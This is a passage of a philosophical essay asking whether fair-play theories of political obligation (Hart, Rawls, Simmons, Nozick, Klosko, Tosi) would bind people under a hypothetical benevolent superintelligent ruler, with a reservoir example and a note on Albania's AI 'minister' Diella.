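# Fair-play and associative obligations under a nonhuman ruler

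## What is political obligation, and what would it mean to owe it under an AI ruler?

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's own state because it is that state's law. The philosopher T. H. Green seems to have coined the phrase for lectures he gave in 1879–80, but the problem is much older. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates, awaiting execution, tells a friend why he will not escape. He argues that he has in effect agreed to Athens's laws by living there so long, that the city brought him up, and that running away would take advantage of fellow citizens whose obedience has benefited him. Philosophers still work with these arguments, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), no answer to the problem is widely accepted.

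Nearly all of this debate assumes that the rulers are human. If a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, made and enforced the law instead, would its subjects have a moral duty to obey? Philosophers have written little on that exact question, so any answer has to start from what they have written about the duty to obey human rulers.

### Obeying because it is the law

A political obligation is a moral reason to obey a law simply because it is the law. If a law forbids people to water their gardens on weekdays in summer, a resident with a dry lawn may leave her sprinkler off because she fears a fine. That reason is prudential, and she loses it when no inspector is about. She may also leave it off because the reservoir is low and farms downstream need the water. That reason is moral, but she would have it without the law, and she loses it after a fortnight of heavy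 rain. If the law itself still gives her a moral reason to keep the sprinkler off when the reservoir is full and nobody is watching, that reason is her political obligation.

The philosopher A. John Simmons makes the same distinction in *Political Obligation and Authority*. A person who refrains from murder because it is wrong does what the law requires, but his duty is not a political obligation, because murder would be wrong even if it were legal. A duty not to steal that comes from a promise to his mother is not a political obligation either. Ned Dobos, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, adds that where law and morality overlap, political obligation gives the citizen a second reason to do what he ought to do anyway. But laws also forbid conduct that would otherwise be innocent, such as watering a lawn on a Tuesday, and in those cases political obligation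 is the only moral reason to comply.

Many legal philosophers hold that saying the resident has a legal obligation only reports a social fact about the legal system she lives under. People under a tyrannical or hopelessly inept regime have legal obligations to pay its taxes and follow its traffic rules, even if they have no moral duty to do so. On this view, a superintelligence could presumably impose legal obligations on a population that lived under its rules, but it is doubtful whether those people would have a moral duty to obey.

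### What a theory of the duty has to explain

Most theorists want to justify a duty with four features. The distinctive one is content-independence: the rule binds because of where it comes from, whatever its merits. The resident does not first have to decide that a weekday ban is wise. Simmons calls this a "surrender of judgment", though philosophers disagree about how complete it is. Joseph Raz holds that law aims to exclude some considerations from a person's deliberation, so the state of her lawn might not count. Stephen Perry treats the law as a strong reason that she weighs against her other reasons. George Klosko, the leading defender of the fair-play theory, would drop content-independence from the definition.

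An argument by Laura Valentini helps explain Klosko's position. She holds that consent can justify a duty to obey the law as such, but that fair play cannot. The water law suggests why. Someone who promised to obey the law promised to obey its silly rules as well as its sensible ones. If her duty instead rests on the benefits that other people's restraint produces, it does not seem to cover a silly rule that benefits nobody.

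Theorists also want the duty to be general, meaning that it binds nearly everyone in the state and covers all of its laws. The duty can be general even when people's legal obligations differ. A state may require only men to register for military service, for example, as long as men and women alike ought to do whatever the law requires of them. Simmons reports that most writers would count a theory as a failure if it bound only a small minority of citizens. He is less sure that they should, since an otherwise sound theory might show that common opinion was wrong. Raz accepts something close to that result. In his view, the law's authority is piecemeal and varies with the person and the law.

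Another issue is particularity, the idea that people have a special duty to their own state. A general duty to support just institutions does not create one, since just institutions in Sweden deserve support for the same reason as those in the United States. Dobos argues that a citizen's taxes might do more for justice in a poor country than at home, in which case her duty of justice would be a reason to evade them. Simmons takes particularity so seriously that he doubts whether dual citizenship is morally tenable, since nobody can honestly undertake to defend two states against all enemies.

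Particularity also leaves open to whom people owe the duty. Simmons, who has only human states in mind, mentions "our particular states, governments, or fellow citizens". In ordinary politics the choice among them seldom matters much, because citizens staff the government and the government claims to act for them. But if a superintelligence replaced the government, people's fellow citizens and their ruler would be quite different parties, and an argument for a duty to fellow citizens would not automatically support a duty to the ruler.

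Finally, other moral reasons can outweigh the duty. The resident may turn on her sprinkler on a Tuesday to stop a grass fire. Philosophers disagree about how much the duty weighs, and M. B. E. Smith argued in 1973 that it is "at most of trifling weight". His example is a driver who runs a stop sign on an empty road, with nobody there to see or imitate him. Hardly anyone would morally condemn the driver. Smith adds that murder is no worse for being illegal. Dobos observes that one could use the same examples to argue that there is no duty to obey at all. But the stop sign example does not establish this. Breaking a promise to return a borrowed pencil is also trivial, and few people infer from this that promises do not bind.

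### The right to rule

Legitimacy is a ruler's moral right to make and enforce law. On the traditional view, a state has this right if and only if its subjects have a duty to obey, which is called political obligation. Some philosophers separate the right from the duty. Kent Greenawalt argues that a legitimate government's right to make and enforce law gives citizens a duty not to interfere, but no duty to obey. Thomas Christiano replied with the example of a baseball player who does nothing to stop the umpire from calling him out but then refuses to leave the batter's box. The player is surely interfering with the game, and Christiano thinks a citizen who disobeys interferes with the state's work in the same way. William Edmundson avoids the objection by narrowing the duty to not interfering with the administration and enforcement of the law. Awkwardly, a citizen might then have no duty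 to pay a tax and yet have a duty to stand by while the collector takes the money.

Simmons also objects to separating legitimacy from a duty to obey. He argues that states claim their subjects' obedience, and often their loyalty, while a bare right to control people would resemble zookeepers' right to control animals. This objection has some force for human governments, because officials and citizens are the same kind of being, but a superintelligent ruler's position might resemble a zookeeper's. One could coherently hold that such a ruler may make and enforce rules, because human lives go much better when it does, and that a resident who secretly breaks its lawn-watering ban does nothing wrong. So a successful argument for the legitimacy of AI rule would establish a duty to obey only if one already accepts the traditional view that legitimacy entails such a duty.

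### Why consent does not settle it

Most people who believe they have a duty to obey the law probably think they have in some way agreed to obey it. Consent would be an excellent ground for the duty if people had given it, because a promise can cover good and bad rules alike and a person makes it to one state in particular. Critics such as Simmons accept this but object that too few people have made the promise.

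John Locke tried to meet the objection with tacit consent, arguing that a person submits to a government merely by being within its territory. David Hume replied that nobody would think a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. The example assumes that valid consent requires people to know that what they are doing counts as consent and to be able to refuse without unbearable hardship. Residence usually fails both conditions. Voting comes closer to meeting them, but every democracy has citizens who do not vote. An agreement that people *would* have made under suitable conditions is, in Ronald Dworkin's phrase, "no contract at all".

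Harry Beran proposed that states should ask each person to openly accept or refuse political obligation. Those who refused could emigrate, secede with like-minded people, or move to a territory set aside for dissenters. A superintelligence could no doubt run this procedure more thoroughly than any existing state. But Klosko and others doubt that these options are good enough to make acceptance voluntary even in a world of many states, and if a single ruler governed the whole planet, no one could emigrate.

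Consent theory thus implies that most people lack the duty they believe they have, so philosophers have looked for a ground that does not require agreement. Arguments from utility or justice meet that condition but run into the problem of particularity. Two other theories look more promising. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle of fair play, which John Rawls later took up. It holds that whoever benefits from a cooperative scheme sustained by others' restraint owes them similar restraint. In 1986 Dworkin argued for associative obligation, a duty that comes from belonging to a group or relationship, such as a family. If these theories also fail, the case for philosophical anarchism becomes much stronger. Philosophical anarchism is the view that few or no people have a general moral duty to obey the law of existing states.

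Hart's fair-play theory and Dworkin's associative theory both appeal to relations among human beings, who restrain themselves for one another's benefit or belong to the same community. Neither philosopher had to consider a lawmaker outside those relations.

### A ruler that is not human

As of late 2026, no AI system rules any state. Albania has come closest, at least in the headlines. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI-generated avatar called Diella as a "minister" of public procurement (*Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, McGill International Review). In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore described the government's announcement as a plan for the avatar to select all supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year.

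Diella's legal status is far more modest. The presidential decrees behind the scheme made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged the decrees, and the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the court found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It held that no technological tool can create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to public bodies and officials, and that whoever holds a power remains accountable for what they do with the tool's help. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

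Practice also lags behind the first announcement. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that in November 2026 Rama announced a second system and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. An Albanian firm that bids for a public contract is therefore dealing with a human state that uses software, or plans to, and whatever duty the firm has to follow the procurement rules is of the familiar kind.

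Livermore distinguishes "algocracy", in which algorithms support administration inside human institutions, from "algoarchy", in which the officials who might argue, delay or refuse are gone. His algoarchy still concentrates power in a few people. Under a nonhuman ruler, by contrast, a superintelligence makes the law and enforces it over human beings, and no human holds the authority behind it.

Suppose the ruler is also benevolent and competent, so that it aims at the good of its subjects and is very good at achieving it. These are enormous assumptions, and anyone who doubts that people could build such a system, or could recognise one, has good reason to resist its installation. They are useful here because they separate the question of duty from that of safety. Hardly any theorist believes that people have a moral duty to obey a cruel or inept ruler, so a dangerous superintelligence would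 be too easy a case. Under a good one, people would often have excellent reasons to do what the law required, since its water rules would be sensible and breaking them would often do harm. But these reasons come from the content of the rules, so the resident with a dry lawn, a full reservoir and a ban still in force would be in the same position as before.

Much depends on where the benefits come from. In the coordinator case, the superintelligence makes and enforces the rules, but human restraint and work still produce the benefits. For example, it chooses the watering days, reads the meters and issues the fines, but the reservoir lasts through August because residents leave their sprinklers off, and human engineers maintain the pumps with residents' taxes. In the provider case, the superintelligence produces the benefits itself and asks people only to obey. It desalinates seawater with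 its own machines, and supplies food, medicine and policing in the same way.

Any actual arrangement would probably mix the coordinator and provider cases. The distinction between them extends the arguments of Hart, Rawls and Dworkin, none of whom drew it, to a ruler they did not discuss. In the coordinator case, a resident who turns on her sprinkler uses water that her neighbours saved by leaving theirs off. In the provider case, the same amount of water is available, but none of it comes from her neighbours' restraint.

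## How can benefiting from other people's restraint create a duty to obey the law?

A resident who waters her lawn while her neighbours keep their sprinklers off has promised them nothing, and she may use too little water to affect anyone. Hart and Rawls thought her neighbours could still have a complaint against her. They thought the same kind of complaint arises in politics, so a citizen who breaks the law can wrong the fellow citizens who obey it.

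### Hart's principle and Rawls's conditions

C. D. Broad alluded to the idea in 1916, but Hart gave it its first concise statement in his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* Hart thought philosophers were wrong to treat political obligation as a form of promising or consent, and traced it instead to what he called "mutuality of restrictions". When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, he held, those who have kept the rules have a right that everyone who has benefited from their restraint do the same. The matching duty is a directed duty, so anyone who breaks it wrongs particular people, in this case the other cooperators. As Simmons observed in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), both a tenants' campaign to improve their building and a whole society's effort to keep public order seem to count as such enterprises.

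Hart left much open, including whether everyone who benefits comes under the duty or only those who take part. Rawls was more definite in his 1964 essay *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play*. *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011) describes his starting claim, that a citizen's duty to obey is one instance of the duty of fair play and so needs no moral principle of its own. He calls this duty prima facie, because other moral reasons can outweigh it. On Rawls's account a person has the duty when five conditions hold:

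1. The scheme of cooperation is just and mutually beneficial.
2. It yields its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperation costs each person something, or at least restricts their liberty.
4. There is room for free riding, since someone who knows that the others will do their part can share in the gain without doing his own.
5. The person has accepted the benefits.

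The last condition is Rawls's main departure from Hart, who asked only that a person have benefited. In *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, a comment on the essay, the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray spelled out that on Rawls's account the duty comes from a voluntary choice I once made to accept the benefits of social cooperation. Most citizens would have trouble saying when they made that choice, and much of the later debate is about whether they need to have made it.

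Simmons doubts that a scheme must be just to create duties of fair play. Partners in a crime seem able to treat one another unfairly, for example when one skips his turn as lookout. Perhaps Rawls required justice to protect people who get less than a fair share of the benefits. But then the requirement is too broad, because it also releases members who do get a fair share. Simmons would scale each person's burdens to the benefits the scheme allots them, so that a badly treated member owes little and a favoured one owes a lot. The scheme's injustice can still give both a stronger reason to oppose it.

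Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, points out that promises raise the same puzzle. If a hired killer takes the money and then does nothing, one can say that a promise to murder never binds, or that it creates a weak duty that the duty not to murder easily overrides. Defenders of fair play can give the same answer about fair play that they prefer for promises.

### A hundred households and one hold-out

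Numbers make the structure Hart and Rawls had in mind easier to see. Suppose a hundred households draw on one reservoir in a dry summer. Each can stop watering its lawn, losing 1 unit of whatever it values. Each household's restraint helps keep tap water steady through August, a benefit of 3 units that all hundred share equally. So every household gets 0.03 units from each household that holds back, including itself. If all of them hold back, each receives 3 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If none does, each nets 0.

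If one household keeps its sprinkler on, the other ninety-nine produce 297 units, or 2.97 for each of the hundred. The household that kept its sprinkler on gives up nothing and nets 2.97, while the others each net 1.97. It does 0.97 better than it would have by joining in. That gap is the same however many others join in, because a household gives up 1 unit through its own restraint and gets back only 0.03.

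| Households that hold back | Each of these nets | Each household that keeps watering nets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | – |
| 99 | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 34 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 |

Any household can work this out, but if they all acted on it, each would end up with nothing instead of 2 units. Rawls's fourth condition describes this instability.

The table also bears on his second condition, that the scheme needs nearly everyone to cooperate. This scheme does not, since even fifty cooperating households come out ahead. Yet a household that takes 1.5 units from the efforts of fifty neighbours seems to treat them no better than one that takes 2.97 units from the efforts of ninety-nine. Simmons rejects the condition for this reason. Free riding does more damage when a scheme is fragile, but he thinks it is unfair either way.

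Each neighbour loses only 0.03 units to the lone hold-out, or 1.5 per cent of what they would have had. The ninety-nine losses add up to 2.97, about three times the hold-out's gain, so someone who cares only about total welfare could object too. But the neighbours have a complaint that does not depend on the loss. If the reservoir lasted through August, with the full benefit to everyone, as long as ninety households held back, the lone hold-out would net 3 and the others would still net 2. The neighbours could still ask why this household should have a green lawn when they may not. Any of them would have liked the same exemption, but the reservoir can't supply it to all of them, and the hold-out has it only because the others kept to a rule that the hold-out ignored.

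Simmons describes a similar case, in which a community bans evening lawn-watering to protect the water pressure even though half the members could water without lowering it. He uses it against M. B. E. Smith, who argued that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it denies somebody else a benefit. A member who waters anyway denies nobody a benefit, but Simmons thinks he still takes advantage of people who act in good faith. Hart's principle fits this judgement because it bases the neighbours' right on their having submitted to the rule. Readers who believe that an act is wrong only if it harms someone will not share the judgement, and will find the theory much less appealing in this case.

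### Nozick's loudspeakers

The best-known attack on the principle comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and decide to provide entertainment. They post a list assigning each adult, including you, a day to play records, read news bulletins and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you surely have no duty to take it, since you might rather go without the broadcasts than give up a day.

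Under this scheme, a year of other people's broadcasts may be worth less to you than the one day you would give up. Nozick suggests that the principle should at least require that the benefits a person gets from the others exceed what he gives up by doing his share. The hold-out at the reservoir easily meets this condition, having received 2.97 when doing a share would have meant giving up 1. But Nozick does not think this condition is enough. The broadcasts might be barely worth a day of your time while your neighbours treasure them, and it seems wrong to ask as much of you as of them. Simmons again replies that shares can be proportional to benefits. Perhaps you owe an hour of broadcasting and the enthusiasts owe a day and a half each, though he admits it is unclear whether this would make the demand acceptable.

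Nozick also objects that if receiving a benefit were enough to create a debt, as the principle implies, any group willing to do the work could put a whole town in its debt. A group that throws books into your house can't then bill you for them. If a street-sweeping scheme comes to your town, you don't have to imagine dirt on the street to avoid free riding.

### Accepting a benefit

Simmons agrees with Nozick about the loudspeakers but denies that the example refutes Hart and Rawls. He reads the principle as covering only the participants in a scheme. The listener at the window lives in the neighbourhood but is a bystander to a scheme that other people have built. If you belonged to a venture that greatly increased your income, and you began to send your relatives expensive presents, they would benefit from the venture, but it would be absurd to say that they must do a share of its work.

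Simmons raises an objection to this reply on Nozick's behalf. People seem to become participants by pledging their support, or by doing something that amounts to a pledge. If so, they have already consented, and the principle of fair play adds nothing. Simmons answers that a person can also become a participant by accepting benefits, and he tells a story to show that this differs from consent.

Simmons imagines a neighbourhood where the piped water has turned yellow and tastes unpleasant. A majority at a meeting votes to dig a public well, which the members will pay for and maintain. Jones angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it. His neighbours dig the well anyway, and Jones comes to envy their clean water. Every night he takes some home, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones is a free rider even though he never consented to the scheme. Simmons concludes that he owes a share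 of the work because he accepted the water.

Much then depends on what counts as acceptance. If a mad doctor kidnaps me and injects me with a drug that makes me stronger and more intelligent, I have benefited without accepting anything. In Simmons's analysis, a person accepts a benefit by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Jones does both. He has to go out of his way for the water, which makes it what Simmons calls a "readily available" benefit, one that people can easily do without. Other benefits are "open", meaning that people cannot avoid them without considerable inconvenience. The loudspeakers provide open benefits, because the only escape is to stay indoors with the windows shut. If the neighbours had put on live shows in a rented hall instead, the entertainment would have been readily available. The police supply both kinds of benefit. Their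 patrols protect everyone in the area, but a person who wants an officer to watch her house while she is away has to ask for one.

Simmons allows that people can accept open benefits, but only if they don't regard the benefits as forced on them, think them worth the burden of contributing, and understand that a cooperative scheme provides them. He concedes that ordinary judgements about free riding are less demanding. In his example, a neighbourhood assigns every resident some gardening. Willie, an apartment tenant, enjoys the tidy streets as much as anyone but refuses to help, because he would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his weekends. His neighbours would call him a free rider. Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets all day, enjoys them just as much, but it would be absurd to demand that he do some weeding. Simmons can find no important difference between them.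 Willie is a "member" only because the council gave tenants that status, and it could make Sam an honorary member too. Simmons therefore concludes that the ordinary judgement about Willie is mistaken.

Willie's excuse depends on his sincerely preferring to have neither the benefits nor the burdens rather than both. The hold-out at the reservoir lacks that excuse because it would net 2 units if everyone, including itself, held back and 0 if there were no scheme. It would therefore accept the burdens if that were the only way to get the benefits. In practice, nobody can measure a neighbour's units, and every hold-out has a motive to claim Willie's preference.

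### Why most citizens seem to escape the duty

Most benefits of government are open, meaning that citizens can avoid them only by emigrating. Simmons's examples are the rule of law, military protection, pollution control and the upkeep of highways. People are also born into political communities, and he sees little difference between being dropped into a scheme and having one built up around you. Whether citizens have a duty of fair play therefore depends on their attitudes toward the benefits, and he thinks most people lack the attitudes the duty requires. Many barely notice what they receive. Others, faced with high taxes, military service abroad or laws against their private pleasures, believe that government is not worth the burdens it imposes. Even if they are wrong, they have not taken the benefits willingly. Still others think they buy the benefits from a central authority with their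 taxes. If they feel indebted to anyone, it is to the government and not to their fellow citizens.

Dropping the requirement of acceptance would bring back the principle that Nozick ridiculed. Simmons concludes that fair play can account for the obligations of "only a very few citizens in a very few actual states", and more likely of none. Rawls had reached a similar view by 1971, when he tried instead to base a general duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions.

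On this argument, whether someone has a duty depends heavily on what they happen to believe. Suppose two neighbours enjoy the same security and the same roads. One may have a duty because she understands how paying taxes and obeying the law sustain these benefits, while the other has none because he has never thought about it. Several defenders of fair play see this as a reason to reject Simmons's account of acceptance.

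### Arneson, Klosko and Dagger on unavoidable benefits

Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, sorts fair-play theorists by their response to Nozick. Voluntarists hold that people have a duty only if they accept the benefits or see themselves as participants. Non-voluntarists hold that receiving the benefits is enough when they are important, such as national defence or a liveable environment.

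The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued since 1982 that the duty does not depend on voluntary acceptance. Arneson (2011) replies to the objection that ordinary lawbreakers do not have a free rider's motives. If I take your car without permission, I act wrongly whether or not I meant to mistreat you, since my intentions affect only how much blame I deserve. Similarly, someone who consumes public goods without contributing a fair share acts wrongly, provided the other conditions of the principle hold, even if she does not know the relevant facts. This is a good answer to the claim that ignorance releases people from the duty, but a weaker answer to Willie, who knows all the facts and does not want the bargain. The analogy is also imperfect, because breathing clean air, unlike taking a car, is hardly an action.

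Garrett Cullity reaches a similar conclusion in *Cooperation and Public Goods* by asking what is unfair about the clearest cases of free riding. He argues that the unfairness does not depend on voluntarily accepting the benefits, so the fair-play principle could in theory support political obligations.

Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, begins with goods that people can refuse. Alice comes to her neighbours' potluck dinner without a dish and eats what the others brought. Almost everyone agrees that she does something wrong. But the most important benefits states provide are public goods, which nobody can "accept" in the ordinary sense, so Klosko replaces acceptance with three conditions. The goods must be worth the effort of providing them. They must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning we may assume that nobody could live a satisfactory life without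 them. And the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly.

In Klosko's main example, Anne receives national defence from the burdensome efforts of the people of Community C. She never sought it, and it's unclear how she could have. But because she needs it, we may presume that she would have sought it and paid for it if necessary. Klosko insists that her duty rests on reciprocity, not on this hypothetical consent. Reciprocity requires her to make an appropriate return for what she has received, and she received her security from her fellow citizens' efforts. The presumption distinguishes defence from Nozick's loudspeakers, since people can live perfectly well without their neighbours' records and jokes.

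A presumption can be false in a particular case. A committed pacifist might honestly prefer invasion to an army, so she doesn't want national defence, just as Willie doesn't want tidy gardens. In an earlier article, *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko argues that refusing benefits frees a person from the duty in some circumstances but not others. His theory also covers some laws much more easily than others. It fits a tax that pays for clean water well, but a tax that pays for an opera house needs further argument.

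Christopher Wellman objects that a theory like this is paternalistic, because the state decides what is good for Anne and then makes her pay for it. Wellman would base the duty to obey on rescuing other people from the dangers of life without a state. Klosko replies that the state would still have to decide what is good for the people Anne rescues, and would not consult them either. He grants that the cases are not exactly parallel, and the difference seems to favour Wellman, because forcing Anne to pay for someone else's protection may be unjust but is not paternalistic towards her.

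Richard Dagger's reply to Simmons stays closer to the voluntarist view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagger agrees that people do not become participants just by passively receiving benefits, so the listener at the window owes nothing. But he thinks Simmons draws too sharp a line between receiving and accepting, because many people take an active part in a cooperative practice without being aware that they are taking on a duty. A woman who sues her builder and calls the police about a burglary has done more than passively receive benefits, even if she has never considered who makes them possible. Dagger's chapter *Political Obligation as Fair Play* also treats respect for the rule of law as integral to the theory.

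This may be the most natural description of how citizens live. It works best for services that people request, and Simmons could count many of those as readily available benefits anyway. The real disagreement is over whether the woman must know that her fellow citizens' cooperation supports the court. Dagger's proposal less clearly applies to a recluse who simply enjoys the peace.

### Is Klosko's theory about fair play?

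Simmons also objects, in later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Klosko's theory is a "disguised Natural Duty theory". He thinks it implicitly relies on a duty to help provide one's own society with essential goods. A natural duty is one that people have regardless of their past dealings, such as the duty not to harm others. He suspects that Klosko's examples persuade us because defence and clean air matter so much. If everyone desperately needs these goods, people ought to help supply them, whether or not they have taken advantage of anybody. John Horton and Leslie Green have made similar criticisms.

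Klosko answers by varying the defence example. Suppose that Ben, unlike Anne, lives outside the area that Community C protects. If neither contributed, C's members would have a much stronger complaint against Anne. A duty simply to help provide other people with essential goods can't explain this difference, because Anne and Ben would both owe it to C. Carl lives in D-land, and he seems to owe his contribution to the people there because they are the ones who protect him.

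He also considers how much sacrifice a duty can require. We would condemn April for letting Bob drown in a swimming pool to save her shoes, but we would probably not condemn Dan for refusing to enter a burning building that might collapse on him. On the usual view, duties to help others no longer bind us when they require great sacrifice. But states demand heavy taxes and sometimes military service. Reciprocity can explain these demands, since the people who protect Anne bear heavy burdens for her.

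His last example, clean air, is like the hundred households on a larger scale. Adam's compatriots keep the air clean by fitting catalytic converters and severely restricting their driving. The community is so large that nobody could detect the difference if Adam did neither, so a duty to supply others with clean air doesn't easily explain why he should contribute. Fair play readily explains it, because he would be enjoying the benefits of the others' restraint while exempting himself.

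These cases make it hard to believe that receiving benefits is irrelevant, but they don't show that it is enough to create a duty to obey. Someone who shares Simmons's view of acceptance can agree that C's members have more reason to be annoyed with Anne than with Ben, but deny that this gives them a right to her obedience, since she never asked for protection.

### Why the return has to be obedience

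Suppose the hold-out at the reservoir does owe something. It might offer to leave its sprinkler on and spend a few hours mending the pumps instead, which would be as much of a burden as turning the sprinkler off. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu argues that the theory has a gap here. People who benefit from a scheme may owe its members something in return, but it doesn't follow that they must provide it by obeying the scheme's rules. The gap would defeat the theory as an account of political obligation, which has to explain a duty to obey.

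Tosi tries to close this gap by comparing fair play with consent. He calls both transactional principles because they explain special rights and duties by past dealings between particular people. The parties to a contract commit themselves by expressing their will, and the terms specify what they must do. In fair play, a person becomes committed by accepting the benefits, and the rules of the scheme specify what that person must do. If you agreed to paint my fence, you can't fulfill that agreement by mowing my lawn, even if mowing is harder work. Likewise, a member who must hold back from watering can't repair the pump instead unless the rules allow it.

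Tosi also draws on Rawls's remark that, in fairness, the benefit of a joint effort belongs to no one until people have some understanding about how to share it. The rules are then something like an open offer from the cooperators, and a person who takes the benefit but contributes in a way she chose herself has ignored their terms. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, likewise claims that fairness has an advantage over gratitude and tacit consent because it can settle exactly what people owe.

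Zhu also argues that fair play reduces to consent. Suppose a railway has no barriers, and passengers are supposed to buy tickets from a machine. On Zhu's view, a passenger who boards without a ticket has tacitly agreed to pay, much as someone who orders a meal has agreed to pay the bill. Tosi replies that walking past the ticket machine is about as clear a sign as she could give that she does *not* agree to pay. Her duty to buy a ticket must therefore have another source, plausibly the other riders' payments.

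Daniel McDermott suspects that the principle reduces to gratitude. If a single owner had dug Jones's well, Jones would still owe something for the water, so the cooperative scheme seems to make no difference. Tosi answers that Jones has no fair-play duty even in the original story, one of the principle's central examples. The neighbours made no rule under which a latecomer could join, so Jones had no terms to keep, though he may be a free rider and may have violated their property rights.

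The appeal to rules also helps with Laura Valentini's problem that fair play does not seem to cover a silly law that benefits nobody. Michael Huemer illustrates the problem with a lifeboat that is taking on water. The passengers ask Bob for a plan, and he tells them to bail, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with their belts and pay fifty dollars each to Sally, who helped him get elected. Most of them do all four. Huemer thinks that a passenger who only bails treats nobody unfairly.

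Tosi replies that people who must cooperate often disagree about what works. Each passenger may be willing to follow rules he thinks useless only if the others will follow rules that *they* think useless, and if nobody can make such a binding commitment, the boat sinks. Only the system of rules as a whole has to produce benefits. His argument is persuasive for honest disagreements about how to stay afloat, but it does not justify the payment to Sally, which looks like plain corruption. A defender of fair play would do better to exclude that rule as unfair.

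The same reasoning lets Tosi explain how a duty of fair play could attach to a new law as soon as officials enact it. William Edmundson had denied this. He argued that if the state sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and drivers settle on 65, fairness to other drivers requires driving at 65. If drivers do settle on 55, the duty comes from their practice, which the announcement merely helped to cause. Tosi answers that complex schemes include rules about making rules, and participants owe each other submission to those rules too. So if the scheme as a whole is fair and beneficial, and its rules authorise certain officials to change the speed limit, the new limit creates a duty once they declare it.

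Who has this duty depends on what commits a person to the scheme. Tosi treats acceptance as a state of mind. A person accepts the benefits if she welcomes them, she knows the rules, and the benefits outweigh the burden of following those rules. He also thinks that merely receiving benefits is sometimes enough, though he does not defend that view in the article. The analogy with contract is strong for the railway passenger, who knows the terms and takes the ride. It is much weaker for a person who merely receives police protection, since contracts bind people because they agreed to the terms.

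### Is a state a cooperative scheme?

Whether unavoidable benefits can create obligations remains unsettled, as does whether a state resembles the hundred households at all. Simmons thinks it does not. He holds that a cooperative scheme in the strict sense requires a common plan or purpose and people's awareness that they are working together, and he doubts that many of us could honestly describe our political lives in those terms. Society is cooperative in the looser sense that its rules tend to benefit everyone, but he points out that our confidence in the principle comes from cases like neighbourhood wells, not from cooperation in this looser sense. He also holds that only reasonably democratic communities are even candidates for a fair-play account. Klosko requires much less, only that nearly everyone bears burdens that together produce the good.

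Calvin Normore worries that the fair-play principle is "powerfully conservative", since it ties people to whatever scheme exists, even if a different one would have served them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a duty to fellow participants does not stop anyone from trying to change the scheme, perhaps even by civil disobedience.

Patrick Durning asks whether the benefits of people merely doing what the law requires differ from the benefits of their doing it because the law requires it. If they don't, he sees no reason to think that true cooperation produces the benefits, and so no reason to think that those who receive them have a duty of fair play. Suppose that ninety-nine households kept their sprinklers off only because they feared a fine. On Simmons's strict understanding of cooperation, they were not cooperating, and the hold-out has not betrayed a common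 effort. Yet they still have brown lawns, and the hold-out still has water that they went without. Hart's formulation refers only to their submission to the rules, not to their reasons for submitting.

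## Does fair play still bind people when the ruler takes no part in the scheme?

Hart expected cooperative schemes to have officials. In a passage that Simmons quotes, he wrote that the rules may give officials the authority to enforce obedience, but that the moral obligation to obey is "due to the cooperating members of the society". So an official who fines the hold-out household at the reservoir is enforcing an obligation that the household owes to the other ninety-nine.

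Hart had human officials in mind, but his point does not seem to depend on that. In the coordinator case, a superintelligence takes over the officials' work, but the residents still save the water. The resident with the dry lawn benefits because her neighbours have kept the rules. If this gives her a duty to keep them too, she owes it to her neighbours, not to the ruler. Whether the ruler is human would then make no difference to whether she has the duty.

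Suppose the residents learn in September that a superintelligence secretly replaced their human water board in June and left the rules unchanged. A household that watered all summer could hardly claim it had owed its neighbours nothing since June, because they still went without watering in July and August, as they had the year before. The switch might make the residents furious with the board, but not with one another.

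If the resident owes the duty to her neighbours, then they, not the ruler, can release her from it. If the ruler did not fine a favourite household that broke the ban, that household would still be treating the others unfairly. And if all hundred households preferred green lawns to a full reservoir and agreed to drop the ban, a resident who watered would not wrong her neighbours, even if the ruler kept the ban in force. Fair play would then give her no reason to comply, though she might have other reasons, such as the needs of farms downstream.

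### Hobbes's sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a ruler with a similar position in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people without a government, whose rivalry keeps them in a state of war. To escape it, each person makes a covenant with every other to obey a sovereign. The sovereign makes no covenant with any of them, so Hobbes concluded that it cannot break the covenant, whatever it does.

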